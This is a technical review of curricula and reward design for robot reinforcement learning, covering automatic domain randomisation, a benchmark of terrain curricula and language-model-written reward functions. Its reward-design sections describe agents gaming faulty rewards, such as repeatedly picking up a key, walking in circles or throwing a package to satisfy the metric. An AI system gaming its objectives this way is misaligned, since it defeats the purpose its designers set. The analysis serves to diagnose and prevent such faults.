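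They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. The team interfered after the 10th and 30th flips by erasing the network's memory, changing the physics or disabling a random joint. Each time, the next flip was slower and the following ones sped up again. The timings include only trials that completed all 50 flips, because otherwise the hardest simulations would have dropped out early and made the policy appear to improve.

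Part of the initial speed-up occurred because each trial began with the cube in a random position, while later flips began from wherever the hand had left it. Erasing the memory is the better test because it changes neither the physics nor the cube's position. Doing so did cause a slowdown, but a much smaller one than at the start of a trial.

Akkaya and colleagues also trained small networks to predict physical parameters from the policy's internal state. After a few seconds, these networks classified the cube as larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy, up from roughly chance at the start. For the cube's mass, accuracy stayed at 50 to 60%. In block policies, accuracy for size rose from 68% to 83% as ADR's ranges widened. This shows that the memory contains the information, and the erasure test suggests that the policy uses it. The comparison did not include a matching policy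 without memory, which would have shown how much of the real hand's success depends on adaptation.

If the policy does adapt this way, a curriculum that distorts the odds of meeting each environment should also do less harm, because the policy can infer hidden facts such as the cube's size from its first few moves.

### What people still chose

OpenAI claimed that ADR removes the need for domain knowledge. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes it only as automating part of the design. People chose which parameters could vary, the formula for varying each one, the two thresholds, the step size and the number of results per update. They also wrote the reward, which gave points for moving closer to the goal and 5 for reaching it, and deducted 20 for dropping the cube. The policy observed noisy fingertip positions, the cube's pose and face angles, and the goal. During training, a separate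 value network also received the simulator's exact state.

ADR can't vary an effect that the simulator leaves out. To cover such effects, Akkaya and colleagues added small neural networks, with random weights redrawn every episode, that disturbed the hand's actions and applied forces to the cube. ADR controlled the strength of these disturbances. In simulation, policies trained with the random networks transferred better than those trained against a learned adversary, which Akkaya and colleagues attributed to the variety of the random disturbances. The result is another reason to doubt that a PAIRED-style adversary is worth training.

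### Later versions of the same idea

Robot researchers still widen ranges as performance improves, often with simpler rules. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) multiplies all ranges by a single coefficient between 0 and 1. The coefficient rises by 0.01 when a robot finishes an episode without falling and follows its commanded speed closely, and falls by 0.01 otherwise. *ADEPT* (2026), on robot hands, uses ADR to widen narrow ranges, but people set the final ranges in advance. Some projects don't adapt training to performance. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) increases gravity from zero to its normal strength on a fixed schedule. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) sets its ranges by hand and varies only a few parameters, because that is easier to tune. A language model can also propose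 the ranges, as in DrEureka.

ADR bounds each parameter separately, which is a problem if the hand can hold a heavy cube or a slippery one, but not a cube that is both. ADR can't exclude that combination without also excluding some heavy cubes or some slippery ones altogether. In *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the separate bounds with a neural network that generates the parameter settings and can exclude such combinations without narrowing either range. Training rewards the network for varied settings and for settings where the policy does well, and penalises it for changing too quickly. They report that their policies succeed on a larger share of the full parameter range than policies trained with fixed ranges or earlier adaptive methods.

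*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) makes the training distribution as broad as possible while keeping the policy's success rate above a level that someone still has to choose. Lowering that level can produce a policy that generalises better, because it allows more variety in training.

### When ranges grow too wide

A policy that has to work under very different physics may choose cautious actions that are safe everywhere, even on a normal robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured the effect on a humanoid's forward speed. The typical error was 0.20 metres per second with carefully chosen randomisation ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.35 with narrow ones.

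OpenAI's block policies did not show this trade-off, since their scores in simulation kept rising as the ranges widened. This may be because a policy with memory can identify the hand it is controlling, so it doesn't need one cautious strategy for every hand. Longer training could also explain the result.

Ranges can also grow faster than the policy can learn. In *HORIZON*, Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot on seven groups of physical changes, such as motor strength, added mass and pushes. Their curriculum widens one group at a time and accepts the wider range only if the robot stays up, follows commands and still performs well under the last accepted conditions. If the robot fails any of these tests, the curriculum restores the saved policy and tries a smaller increase. ADR moves the bound back after a failed attempt but keeps the resulting policy. Training collapsed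 when it started with the widest ranges and when the restore step was removed.

Adding more kinds of variation didn't always help either. On a simulated test that pushed all seven groups beyond realistic values, policies trained on only four groups succeeded in 36.8% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for policies trained on all seven, averaged over five training runs each. The seven-group policies did better when only the contact, inertia or starting pose changed, so the best choice depends on which changes the robot will face. Bai and colleagues also report 14.7% for a baseline labelled ADR, but the method they cite is active domain randomisation, not OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation, so this result isn't evidence against OpenAI's algorithm.

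Measurements of the real robot can reduce the need for wide randomisation ranges. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies methods that fit the distribution to recorded data from the real system before training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics of a robot that has to be fast or precise, then randomising only what remains uncertain.

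## Fourteen terrain curricula compared on five walking robots

Most papers on curricula introduce one method and test it against a few others on a task the researchers chose, so they give little help to an engineer picking a curriculum for a walking robot. Gilewicz and colleagues ran fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, with the same learning algorithm and amount of experience. They also included two controls that train on gentler random terrain without selecting levels. The controls did well enough to cast doubt on whether more elaborate methods deserve all the credit they have received.

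### The curriculum engineers already use

The usual curriculum for walking robots is the one Rudin and colleagues wrote by hand for ANYmal. Their simulator has one large landscape of square tiles, each 8 metres wide. The types of terrain lie side by side, and each row of tiles is harder than the one before. A robot starts its next episode one row harder, one row easier or in the same row, depending on how far it walked.

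The positions of the 4,000 robots training at once on the landscape show how training is going. After 500 policy updates, the robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs but still struggled with obstacles and climbing stairs. After 1,000, they had reached the hardest row for every type of terrain. In simulation, the finished policy nearly always climbed 20-centimetre steps, which are close to the limit of ANYmal's leg reach. It did worse on scattered obstacles and couldn't climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees, the steepest in training.

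On the real robot, the policy climbed and descended stairs and got over obstacles. It was less robust than in simulation because the robot's laser-scanned map of the ground contained errors. The errors caused the most trouble at high speed, so the team limited the robot to 0.6 metres per second. The team presents the tests as examples and gives no success rates.

Gilewicz and colleagues call this curriculum the de facto standard for legged robots. *TactileStep* (2026) still uses it to train a humanoid, with a grid of ten rows of difficulty and twenty columns of terrain.

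### Eight numbers and one student

In the benchmark, eight numbers between 0 and 1 describe each level. They set the height and spacing of random bumps, the slope, the height and width of stairs, the width of trenches, and the height and size of blocks. A random level usually combines all these features around a flat starting patch. Lengths scale with the robot's size.

A further number, d, sets the difficulty. If θ is a random level and θ_flat is flat ground, the level at difficulty d is:

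θ_d = θ_flat + d × (θ − θ_flat)

At d = 0.25, for instance, a 16-degree slope with 4-centimetre stairs becomes a 4-degree slope with 1-centimetre stairs.

The robots are Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, a robot from Wrocław University of Science and Technology. All five learn with PPO. Unlike ANYmal, they are blind, meaning their observations contain no terrain measurements. Only the value function receives terrain heights, so that curricula that use its errors to score levels can distinguish between the levels.

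In each round, 256 levels each hold 32 copies of the robot for one episode. W01-TEK trains for 300 million steps and the others for a billion. Fourteen curricula, five robots and five random seeds make 350 training runs, which took 306 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors. These are the curricula:

| Curricula | Levels they train on |
|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | New random levels at full difficulty |
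| Easy randomisation | New random levels at d = 0.1 |
| Mixed randomisation | New random levels, each at a random d between 0 and 1 |
| Terrain curriculum | Random levels whose difficulty rises and falls with success |
| Robust PLR and learnability scoring | Full-difficulty random levels, replayed if they score highly |
| ACCEL and three variants | Easy random levels, replayed and edited if they score highly |
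| PAIRED and three variants | Levels from a trained adversary or, in one variant, edited easy levels |

Easy and mixed randomisation are the controls. If a curriculum does no better than they do, its method of selecting levels has added nothing.

The terrain curriculum is adapted from the one for ANYmal. Each group of 32 robots keeps one random level for the whole run, and its difficulty varies between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. The difficulty goes up a step when at least half of the group succeeds, and down a step when the group's average distance is less than half the commanded distance.

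Gilewicz and colleagues tested the final policies on random levels at d = 0.25, d = 0.5 and full difficulty, and on the held-out suite of plain staircases, trenches and other regular terrain. Four test sets and five robots give twenty rankings. In each ranking, their top group consists of the curriculum with the best average and every other curriculum that is not significantly worse across the five seeds.

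### Where the gains on random terrain come from

The terrain curriculum is in 13 of the 20 top groups and ACCEL is in 11. Uniform randomisation and robust PLR are in none, and the original PAIRED is in one. Go1 and Barkour show most clearly what lies behind these counts. Their success rates, in per cent, were:

| Curriculum | Go1, random (d = 0.25) | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random (d = 0.25) | Barkour, held-out |
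|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Easy randomisation | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Mixed randomisation | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Learnability scoring | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| ACCEL, learning progress | 64.0 | 40.4 | 59.0 | 30.1 |
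| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

Replacing full-difficulty levels with easy ones raised Go1's success on random terrain by 26.7 points. The terrain curriculum, which also decides when to make a level harder, scored only 0.7 points higher than using easy levels alone, well within the variation between seeds. On this measure, nearly all of the curriculum's advantage over uniform randomisation comes from training on easier terrain.

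Easy randomisation, which trains only on gentle terrain, also beat uniform randomisation at full difficulty, where the test levels come from exactly the distribution that uniform randomisation trains on. Its advantage at d = 0.25 is therefore not just a result of that difficulty being much closer to 0.1 than to 1. At full difficulty, Go1 succeeded on 3.9% of levels after uniform randomisation, 13.2% after easy randomisation and 19.1% after the terrain curriculum. Uniform randomisation probably does worse because Go1 falls on almost all of these levels, so most of its training episodes contain little that PPO can learn from.

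The size of the effect depends on how well the range of levels suits the robot. Gilewicz and colleagues used W01-TEK to set the range, so that full-difficulty levels would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible for that robot. On W01-TEK, uniform randomisation reached 84.5% on random levels at d = 0.25, not far below easy randomisation at 90.2% or the best result of 91.2%. The same range is so hard for Go2, Barkour and Spot that no curriculum solved more than 5% of full-difficulty levels. An engineer could therefore get much of the benefit without any curriculum by choosing a sensible range for each robot.

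Selecting levels helped when the levels were too hard to begin with. Robust PLR draws on the same random levels as uniform randomisation, but its success was 11 points higher on Go1 and 12.6 points higher on Barkour. It made no significant difference on the other three robots, and it was still well behind easy randomisation on Go1 and Barkour.

These results also make earlier comparisons between ACCEL and PLR harder to interpret. ACCEL usually starts from easy levels and PLR from random ones, so ACCEL can score higher because of its starting levels even if its edits contribute nothing. On random terrain, ACCEL did worse than easy randomisation on Go1 and had a lower average on Barkour, so there is no sign that editing helped. On held-out terrain, ACCEL was 6.5 points better than easy randomisation on Go1 and 10 points better on Barkour, which is evidence that editing the easy levels teaches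 the robots more than the easy levels alone.

### Why held-out terrain changes the ranking

Easy randomisation and the terrain curriculum were almost equal on Go1's random levels but 7.2 points apart on held-out terrain. Some of that difference comes from practising on a range of difficulties, because mixed randomisation closed more than half of it without adapting to the robot. On Barkour the gap was 14.5 points and mixed randomisation closed less than half of it, so adjusting the difficulty to the robot's success appears to help there.

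On Barkour, learnability scoring solved only 31.1% of random levels, about half as many as easy randomisation, but its 45.2% on held-out terrain was the best of all fourteen curricula.

Gilewicz and colleagues also tested each policy on one terrain feature at a time, and the results suggest an explanation. Almost every random level contains narrow trenches, and lowering d makes them narrower but not shallower. On Barkour, students of only six curricula could cross even a narrow gap at least half the time. The same six did best on random terrain, where the worst of them scored 51.1% and the best of the other eight scored 36.4%. Learnability scoring was among those eight, but its students could climb 4.4-centimetre stairs (before scaling for the robot's size), compared with 3.5 centimetres after easy randomisation, and they managed the highest blocks. Their weakness with gaps mattered much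 less on the held-out terrain, because only one of its seven families consists of trenches.

If this explanation is right, Barkour's score on random levels mostly reflects whether it can cross small gaps. An engineer who tested only on random levels would consider easy randomisation as good as the terrain curriculum and would reject learnability scoring. Both would be mistakes for a robot that has to climb stairs, but rejecting learnability scoring would be sensible for one that has to cross cracked ground.

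The curricula that did best on average were weak on a kind of terrain that the random levels don't contain, so only a test on that terrain could reveal the problem. Their high averages did not come at the expense of the hardest random levels. On every robot except Spot, the top group on the hardest quarter of the d = 0.25 levels was the same as the top group for the average, or part of it.

### How far to trust the ranking

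A curriculum can be in a top group because its results are noisy. On W01-TEK's random levels, a PAIRED variant in which the protagonist and antagonist imitate each other averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points between seeds. It was in the top group because its results varied too much to be significantly worse than the best. Easy randomisation averaged 90.2%, varied by only 0.7 points, and was not in the group. On Go2, the robot never learned to walk in some runs of several curricula, which enlarged the top groups in the same way.

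The significance tests are also not corrected for the number of comparisons. Each of the twenty rankings compares thirteen curricula with the leader, which makes 260 comparisons at a 5% threshold, so some of the apparent differences are probably due to chance. The terrain curriculum was in 13 top groups and ACCEL was in 11, but a gap that small means little. Uniform randomisation was in none, which is better evidence of a real difference because it was far behind on several robots.

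Averaging the scores gives similar results to counting top groups. Gilewicz and colleagues rescaled the results so that each robot's worst curriculum scored 0 and its best scored 1, then averaged the middle half of the scores. On held-out terrain, the terrain curriculum scored 0.89, ACCEL 0.87, easy randomisation 0.57 and uniform randomisation 0.33. The uncertainty ranges for the terrain curriculum and ACCEL overlap.

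The ranking may not carry over to a new robot. It was broadly similar on four of the five robots, but the ranking on Spot was unrelated to the others or even reversed, and nobody has explained why. All the curricula were within 3.8 points of each other on Spot's random levels at d = 0.25. The PAIRED variant with mutual imitation came first in every test on Spot, with 23.2% on held-out terrain, but it solved only 0.2% of random levels on Go2.

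Several choices limit the comparison in other ways:

- **One student.** Every result comes from PPO with one set of settings. A blind robot can't adjust its steps to terrain ahead, so the mix of levels in training may matter more to it than to a robot like ANYmal.
- **One budget.** Go1 and Barkour were still improving after a billion steps, and longer training could change their rankings. Replay methods spend a fifth to a quarter of the budget on scoring levels without updating the policy. PAIRED's antagonist trains for free under this accounting, so PAIRED runs take nearly twice as long.
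- **Adapted methods.** Learnability scoring here means robust PLR with a different score, not the full Sampling for Learnability method. The terrain curriculum promotes groups of robots on mixed terrain, whereas the original promotes single robots on one type of terrain.
- **Simulation only.** The tests used simulated robots with standard physics, so they measure robustness to new terrain but not to a heavier body, a slippery floor or the errors of a real sensor.

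### Following the robot's progress

The terrain curriculum requires someone to rank its levels by difficulty. This is easy for stair height, but it is unclear whether walking slowly up stairs is harder than running on gravel. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the ranking by choosing tasks where the robot is improving.

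The LP-ACRL method divides training into stages. At the end of each stage, it calculates the learning progress on each task as the average return in that stage minus the average return in the previous one. In the next stage, it draws each task with a probability proportional to exp(progress/β), so a smaller β concentrates training on the tasks with the most progress. For example, if the average returns on three tasks change by +2, 0 and −1, and β = 1, the probabilities of drawing those tasks in the next stage are 84%, 11% and 4%.

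The robot makes no progress on tasks it has mastered or tasks it can't do at all, so neither kind gets much training. The same is true of levels where the student can only guess, which a curriculum based on learnability would keep selecting.

Some earlier methods used only the size of the change, not its sign, to bring back tasks that the student was forgetting. In the example, this would raise the third task's share from 4% to 24%. Li and colleagues found that this approach worked worse, because returns on difficult tasks fluctuated a lot early in training and the curriculum followed the fluctuations.

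The researchers tested the method on ANYmal with 600 tasks, combining five ranges of forward speed, six of turning speed, five types of terrain and four levels of difficulty. The robot succeeded at a task if it stayed up for more than 900 steps and its errors in forward and turning speed were both below 30%. After 1,500 training iterations, it succeeded at 80% of the tasks. Most of the other methods, which included PLR and uniform sampling, did not reach 80% in 3,000 iterations.

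The comparison leaves out the strongest competing method, the row-based terrain curriculum, which adjusts to the robot's performance. It also leaves out easy randomisation. The only hand-made curriculum it includes raises the maximum speed on a fixed schedule, whether or not the robot can keep up. Li and colleagues also compared average rewards only on the tasks their own method had learned, which favours that method.

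On a real ANYmal, the resulting controller reached 3.0 metres per second on flat ground and 2.5 on stairs, slopes and gravel. Li and colleagues believe 2.5 is the highest speed on rough terrain for this hardware, and it is far above the 0.6 metres per second in the earlier tests. The curriculum may not be the only reason for the speed. To cope with errors in the terrain map, the team trained a second network with memory to imitate the original policy, and this network controlled the real robot. They reported no real-robot results for policies from the other curricula.

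Gilewicz and colleagues tested learning progress only as a way of scoring levels for ACCEL. This variant had the best average on Go1's random levels, at 64.0%, but did worse than ordinary ACCEL on held-out terrain. On four of the five robots, it was within 2.4 points of easy randomisation on both tests. It may have stayed close to its easy starting levels, because a newly edited level has no earlier return to compare with and so scores zero, below every level where the robot is improving. LP-ACRL avoids this problem by using a fixed list of tasks, so the result is weak evidence about the original method.

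### Obstacle courses written as code

A fixed list of tasks, or a set of eight numbers like the benchmark's, limits the terrain a curriculum can produce. Those eight numbers can't describe a ramp that leads to a jump, for example. In *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write obstacle courses as computer programs, much as DiCode later did for the game Craftax. A four-legged robot learned parkour by training on these courses.

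*Eurekaverse* gives a language model a description of the task and some example code, and the model writes programs that generate terrain courses by setting the height of the ground at each point of a grid. Several copies of the robot's policy then train, each on a different subset of the courses. The system tests every policy on all the courses and keeps the best one, which favours policies that can also handle courses they didn't train on. The model then writes new courses and the cycle repeats.

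Liang and colleagues report that the robot gradually learned complex parkour skills in simulation and that these skills transferred to the real world. Most of the methods in the benchmark haven't been tested on these robots in the real world. Liang and colleagues also report better results than with training courses designed by people. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the language model's course design from the benefit of starting with easy courses, a distinction that the benchmark's two randomisation controls made possible.

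## Reward functions written by language models

In Eureka, the earlier system that Eurekaverse is named after, a language model writes the reward function rather than the terrain. An agent can exploit a faulty reward function whether a person or a program wrote it.

### Bonuses and potentials

Suppose a robot has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and its only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a designer might add a bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key. If the robot can also drop the key, it can collect the bonus more than once. Picking up the key ten times earns 2, while picking it up once and reaching the goal earns 1.2.

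Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a kind of bonus that avoids this problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the potential of each state along the way is added when the robot enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy then gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

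In the key example, let the potential be 0.2 while the robot holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. Picking up the key earns 0.2, but dropping it costs 0.2:

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With a bonus per pick-up | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the key to the door and reaches the goal | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Picks up and drops the key ten times, never reaches the goal | 0 | 2 | 0 |

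The first robot also loses its 0.2 when the episode ends. The potential can still speed up learning, because the robot gets a positive signal as soon as it finds the key.

Giving the bonus only once per episode would prevent the repeated pick-ups, but it can still change which behaviour is best, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. For example, when the door is already open, the robot may still fetch the key if the detour reduces its other rewards by less than 0.2. Most reward shaping in practice uses such bonuses, as does most of the reward code that language models write, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to either.

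Researchers automated parts of reward design before language models could write code. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) mentions evolutionary methods from 2010 onwards that tuned the parameters of templates people had designed. Hu and colleagues (2020) had the training algorithm learn how to use a shaping reward that a person supplied.

### How Eureka works

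Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) did away with the template in *Eureka*. The system repeats a cycle:

1. A language model receives the simulator's source code for the environment and a short description of the task, such as "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible".
2. It writes a batch of reward functions as Python programs. Some may crash or teach nothing, so a batch improves the odds of getting a usable one.
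3. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each reward function.
4. A success metric written by a person scores the policies. For the ant, this could be its forward speed. The reward function behind the best policy goes through to the next step.
5. A program summarises the training in text, including the score and how the value of each part of the reward changed over time.
6. The language model reads the summary and the best reward function, then writes a new batch.

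This method is Park and colleagues' outer loop with a language model replacing the engineer. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran Eureka for their own comparison with five rounds of eight candidates, so each finished reward function required forty training runs.

Cardenoso and Caarls report that in the original tests of Eureka, which used GPT-4, it outperformed the experts' reward functions on most tasks. That result made Eureka the standard baseline for later systems. Other researchers have applied Eureka's loop to observations and actions.

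DrEureka (2024) extended Eureka to real robots. Its language model also proposes the ranges for randomising the simulator's physics. The prompt includes an instruction to consider safety, which, according to Lee and colleagues, made the resulting rewards harder to hack. Such instructions matter for a real robot because rewarding speed alone can favour violent movements that damage the motors.

### How generated rewards go wrong

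Wang and colleagues examined why reward functions written by language models fail. Most of their tests used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds that includes DoorKey-8×8, which has the same task as the key example. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote the reward functions, and the agents trained with PPO.

In the one-shot condition, the model wrote a reward function once and PPO trained on it for 3,000 episodes. In the refined condition, PPO first trained for a trial of 500 episodes. A program then checked the results for signs of known faults, and the model revised its code. This happened up to three times before the full training run. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, over ten runs:

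| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

One of the two recurring faults was reward flooding, in which small rewards for ordinary actions add up to more than the reward for the task. One generated function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps gave as much reward as reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. This is reward hacking, and it works the same way as the repeated pick-ups.

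The other common fault was reward functions that didn't match the environment. Some mixed up the numbers that stand for different actions, for instance, or used data fields that the documentation didn't list. These errors disappeared when the prompt fully described the actions, observations and data fields. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

Shaping can also hurt an agent that is already learning well. On LavaGap, where the agent must get past lava, success fell from 64.4% without shaping to 38.2% with a one-shot reward. Refinement recovered only part of the loss. The same happened on FourRooms, although the handwritten reward did even worse there.

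The one-shot average on DoorKey was 58.3%, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Most of this variation comes from the reward functions. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points when Wang and colleagues repeated the training with a single generated function, but 47.5 when they kept the training seed fixed and changed the function. A user who asks for only one reward function therefore runs a considerable risk of getting a poor one.

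### What the refinement adds

The refined and one-shot conditions differed in several ways, so the rise from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey does not by itself show that refinement caused it. Wang and colleagues ran controls to separate the effects of these differences.

Extra training did not explain the improvement. Agents trained for the same total of 4,500 episodes reached 4.7% success without shaping and 57.9% with a one-shot reward. Giving the model another attempt at writing the code was not enough either. When it received only the numerical results and a request to improve them, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor.

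Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model about common faults. When the prompt included a general list of faults but no diagnosis of the current reward function, the success rate was 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. The model could have received this list before writing its first reward function.

The fairest test therefore gave the one-shot condition the same list and a full description of the environment. Both conditions also shared the same initial reward function and training seed. These are the success rates for three language models, in per cent:

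| Model | Task | Informed one-shot | Refined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 | +15.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −5.6 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | +8.8 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | +15.2 |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Refinement may still help, since five of the differences are positive and each is based on only ten pairs of runs. But the evidence is weak even in the best case, Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where refinement improved four runs and left the other six unchanged. With only four changes, the exact test can't produce a p-value below 0.125, even before the correction.

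A simpler search did at least as well as refinement with diagnosis. It generated two reward functions, kept the better one and revised it twice using only the scores. With Haiku and the same budget, the simpler search reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Refinement with diagnosis reached 94.6% and 46.5%, but neither difference is significant.

The automatic diagnosis also raised false alarms. It warned of reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The simulated running and hopping robots had no definition of success, so their success rate was always recorded as zero, while their rewards could reach about 2,000. The diagnosis therefore raised the warning every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On the hopping robot, the refined rewards led to an average return of 525, compared with 882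 for the standard reward with the same number of episodes. Switching off the false alarms didn't clearly improve the results.

This failure occurs because the program detects reward hacking by looking for high reward without success, and that requires a sound measure of success.

### Throwing the package

The success metric can be wrong too. Lee and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid robot the task of walking to a package, standing behind it and pushing it to a target while keeping contact. Eureka found a reward function that taught the robot to throw the package instead. The benchmark counts the task as a success if the package arrives, so Eureka's search had no basis for rejecting this policy. A search that selects for the metric makes such a gap between the metric and the instruction more likely to matter.

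Their own system, the Reward Design Agent, adds a model that can interpret video. The system first divides the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the back of the box, and writes reward functions with a component for each. After training a policy on each function, it records several episodes. The video model uses these recordings to score each subtask between 0 and 1 and explain what went wrong. The system selects the reward function with the highest average score and revises both the subtasks and the code.

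In one round, the robot pushed the box with its torso. The model scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and noted that the contact was weak. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the contact of the hand touching it less, so pushing without both hands earned no reward for forward movement.

On this task, the robot delivered the package reliably from early in the search, but its alignment score, a rating of how well it followed the instruction, was at first only 0.30 out of 1. The score rose to 0.68 by the end of the search. Eureka's policy scored 0.28, and a policy trained on the benchmark's human-written reward scored 0.08.

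Lee and colleagues then added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time, testing on the package task and on plugging in a charger:

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also continues from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also analyses the recorded episodes | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also divides the task into subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Watching the robot made by far the largest difference. Across the four humanoid tasks, the full system scored 0.70 on alignment and Eureka scored 0.47, though Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. The two systems were much closer on twelve shorter tabletop tasks, which offer fewer ways to reach the goal while ignoring the instruction.

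Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned the alignment scores by rating videos of the final policies. Unlike Eureka, the Reward Design Agent uses similar ratings from GPT-5 to choose its reward functions, so the evaluation measures something very close to what that agent was optimising.

### Visual feedback in October 2026

Two systems from October 2026 include human judgements. In *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), the language model searches for rewards that produce a particular style of movement, such as a trot or a sideways crawl. ROOT keeps a tree of every reward function it has tried, each with a description of the resulting behaviour that a model generates from videos of the robot. If a revision makes the behaviour worse, the search can return to an earlier branch.

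Human raters preferred ROOT's policies in 51 to 63% of comparisons on three of these movements. This is a modest advantage, since the pool of competing policies included some very poor ones. For example, Eureka's policy for the sideways crawl scored below 2% on a measure of leg coordination.

The history appears to matter a great deal. Without it, average accuracy on the three movements fell from 51% to 11%, and it fell to 2% when Sadikoglu and colleagues also removed the visual feedback. Their reported uncertainty covers repeated tests of the selected policies but not repeated searches, so some of these differences could be due to chance in the search.

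The same experiments show why a video model can't simply replace a success metric. A panel of three video models rated one competing policy's trot 3.94 out of 5 on average, but the policy scored 0.0% on a measure that combines staying upright, following the commanded speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly.

For some movements, generating a reference motion for the robot to imitate may work better than generating only a reward function. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of teaching four robots 19 behaviours, all using GPT-6 Astra. One refined rewards in the style of Eureka. Another generated a reference motion and kept it fixed. Their own method, RoboForge, could revise both the motion and the reward based on the policy's behaviour. In a study, 57 participants rated the Eureka-style method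 2.10 on average, the fixed motion 3.60 and RoboForge 3.97.

So most of the improvement came from having a motion to imitate. This makes sense for a behaviour such as a handstand, which is easier to demonstrate than to describe as a sum of rewards. The result also suggests that a stronger language model doesn't make up for the limits of refining rewards alone.

### Searching without a human-written metric

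A video model can choose among policies without a programmed success metric, but its ratings are unreliable. Cardenoso and Caarls tried another approach, in which language models write the metric as code. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a description of the robot and the task in ordinary language:

1. A language model writes eight reward functions, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on each.
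2. Another model works out what good performance would look like and proposes a way to measure it. A third turns the proposal into a program that scores and ranks the policies.
3. The system repeats the second step to create three such programs, and each votes for the best policy.
4. The first model writes variations on the winning reward function. The same three programs judge them in later rounds.

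Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. They then trained new policies on each final reward function with four new random seeds, and compared the results with the reward that came with the simulator. Lower values are better for the first two tasks and higher values for the other three:

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average run | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run |
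|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, angle error × 1,000 | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average run of both systems did worse than the original reward on all five tasks. The best of ten runs beat it on four, though often by small margins.

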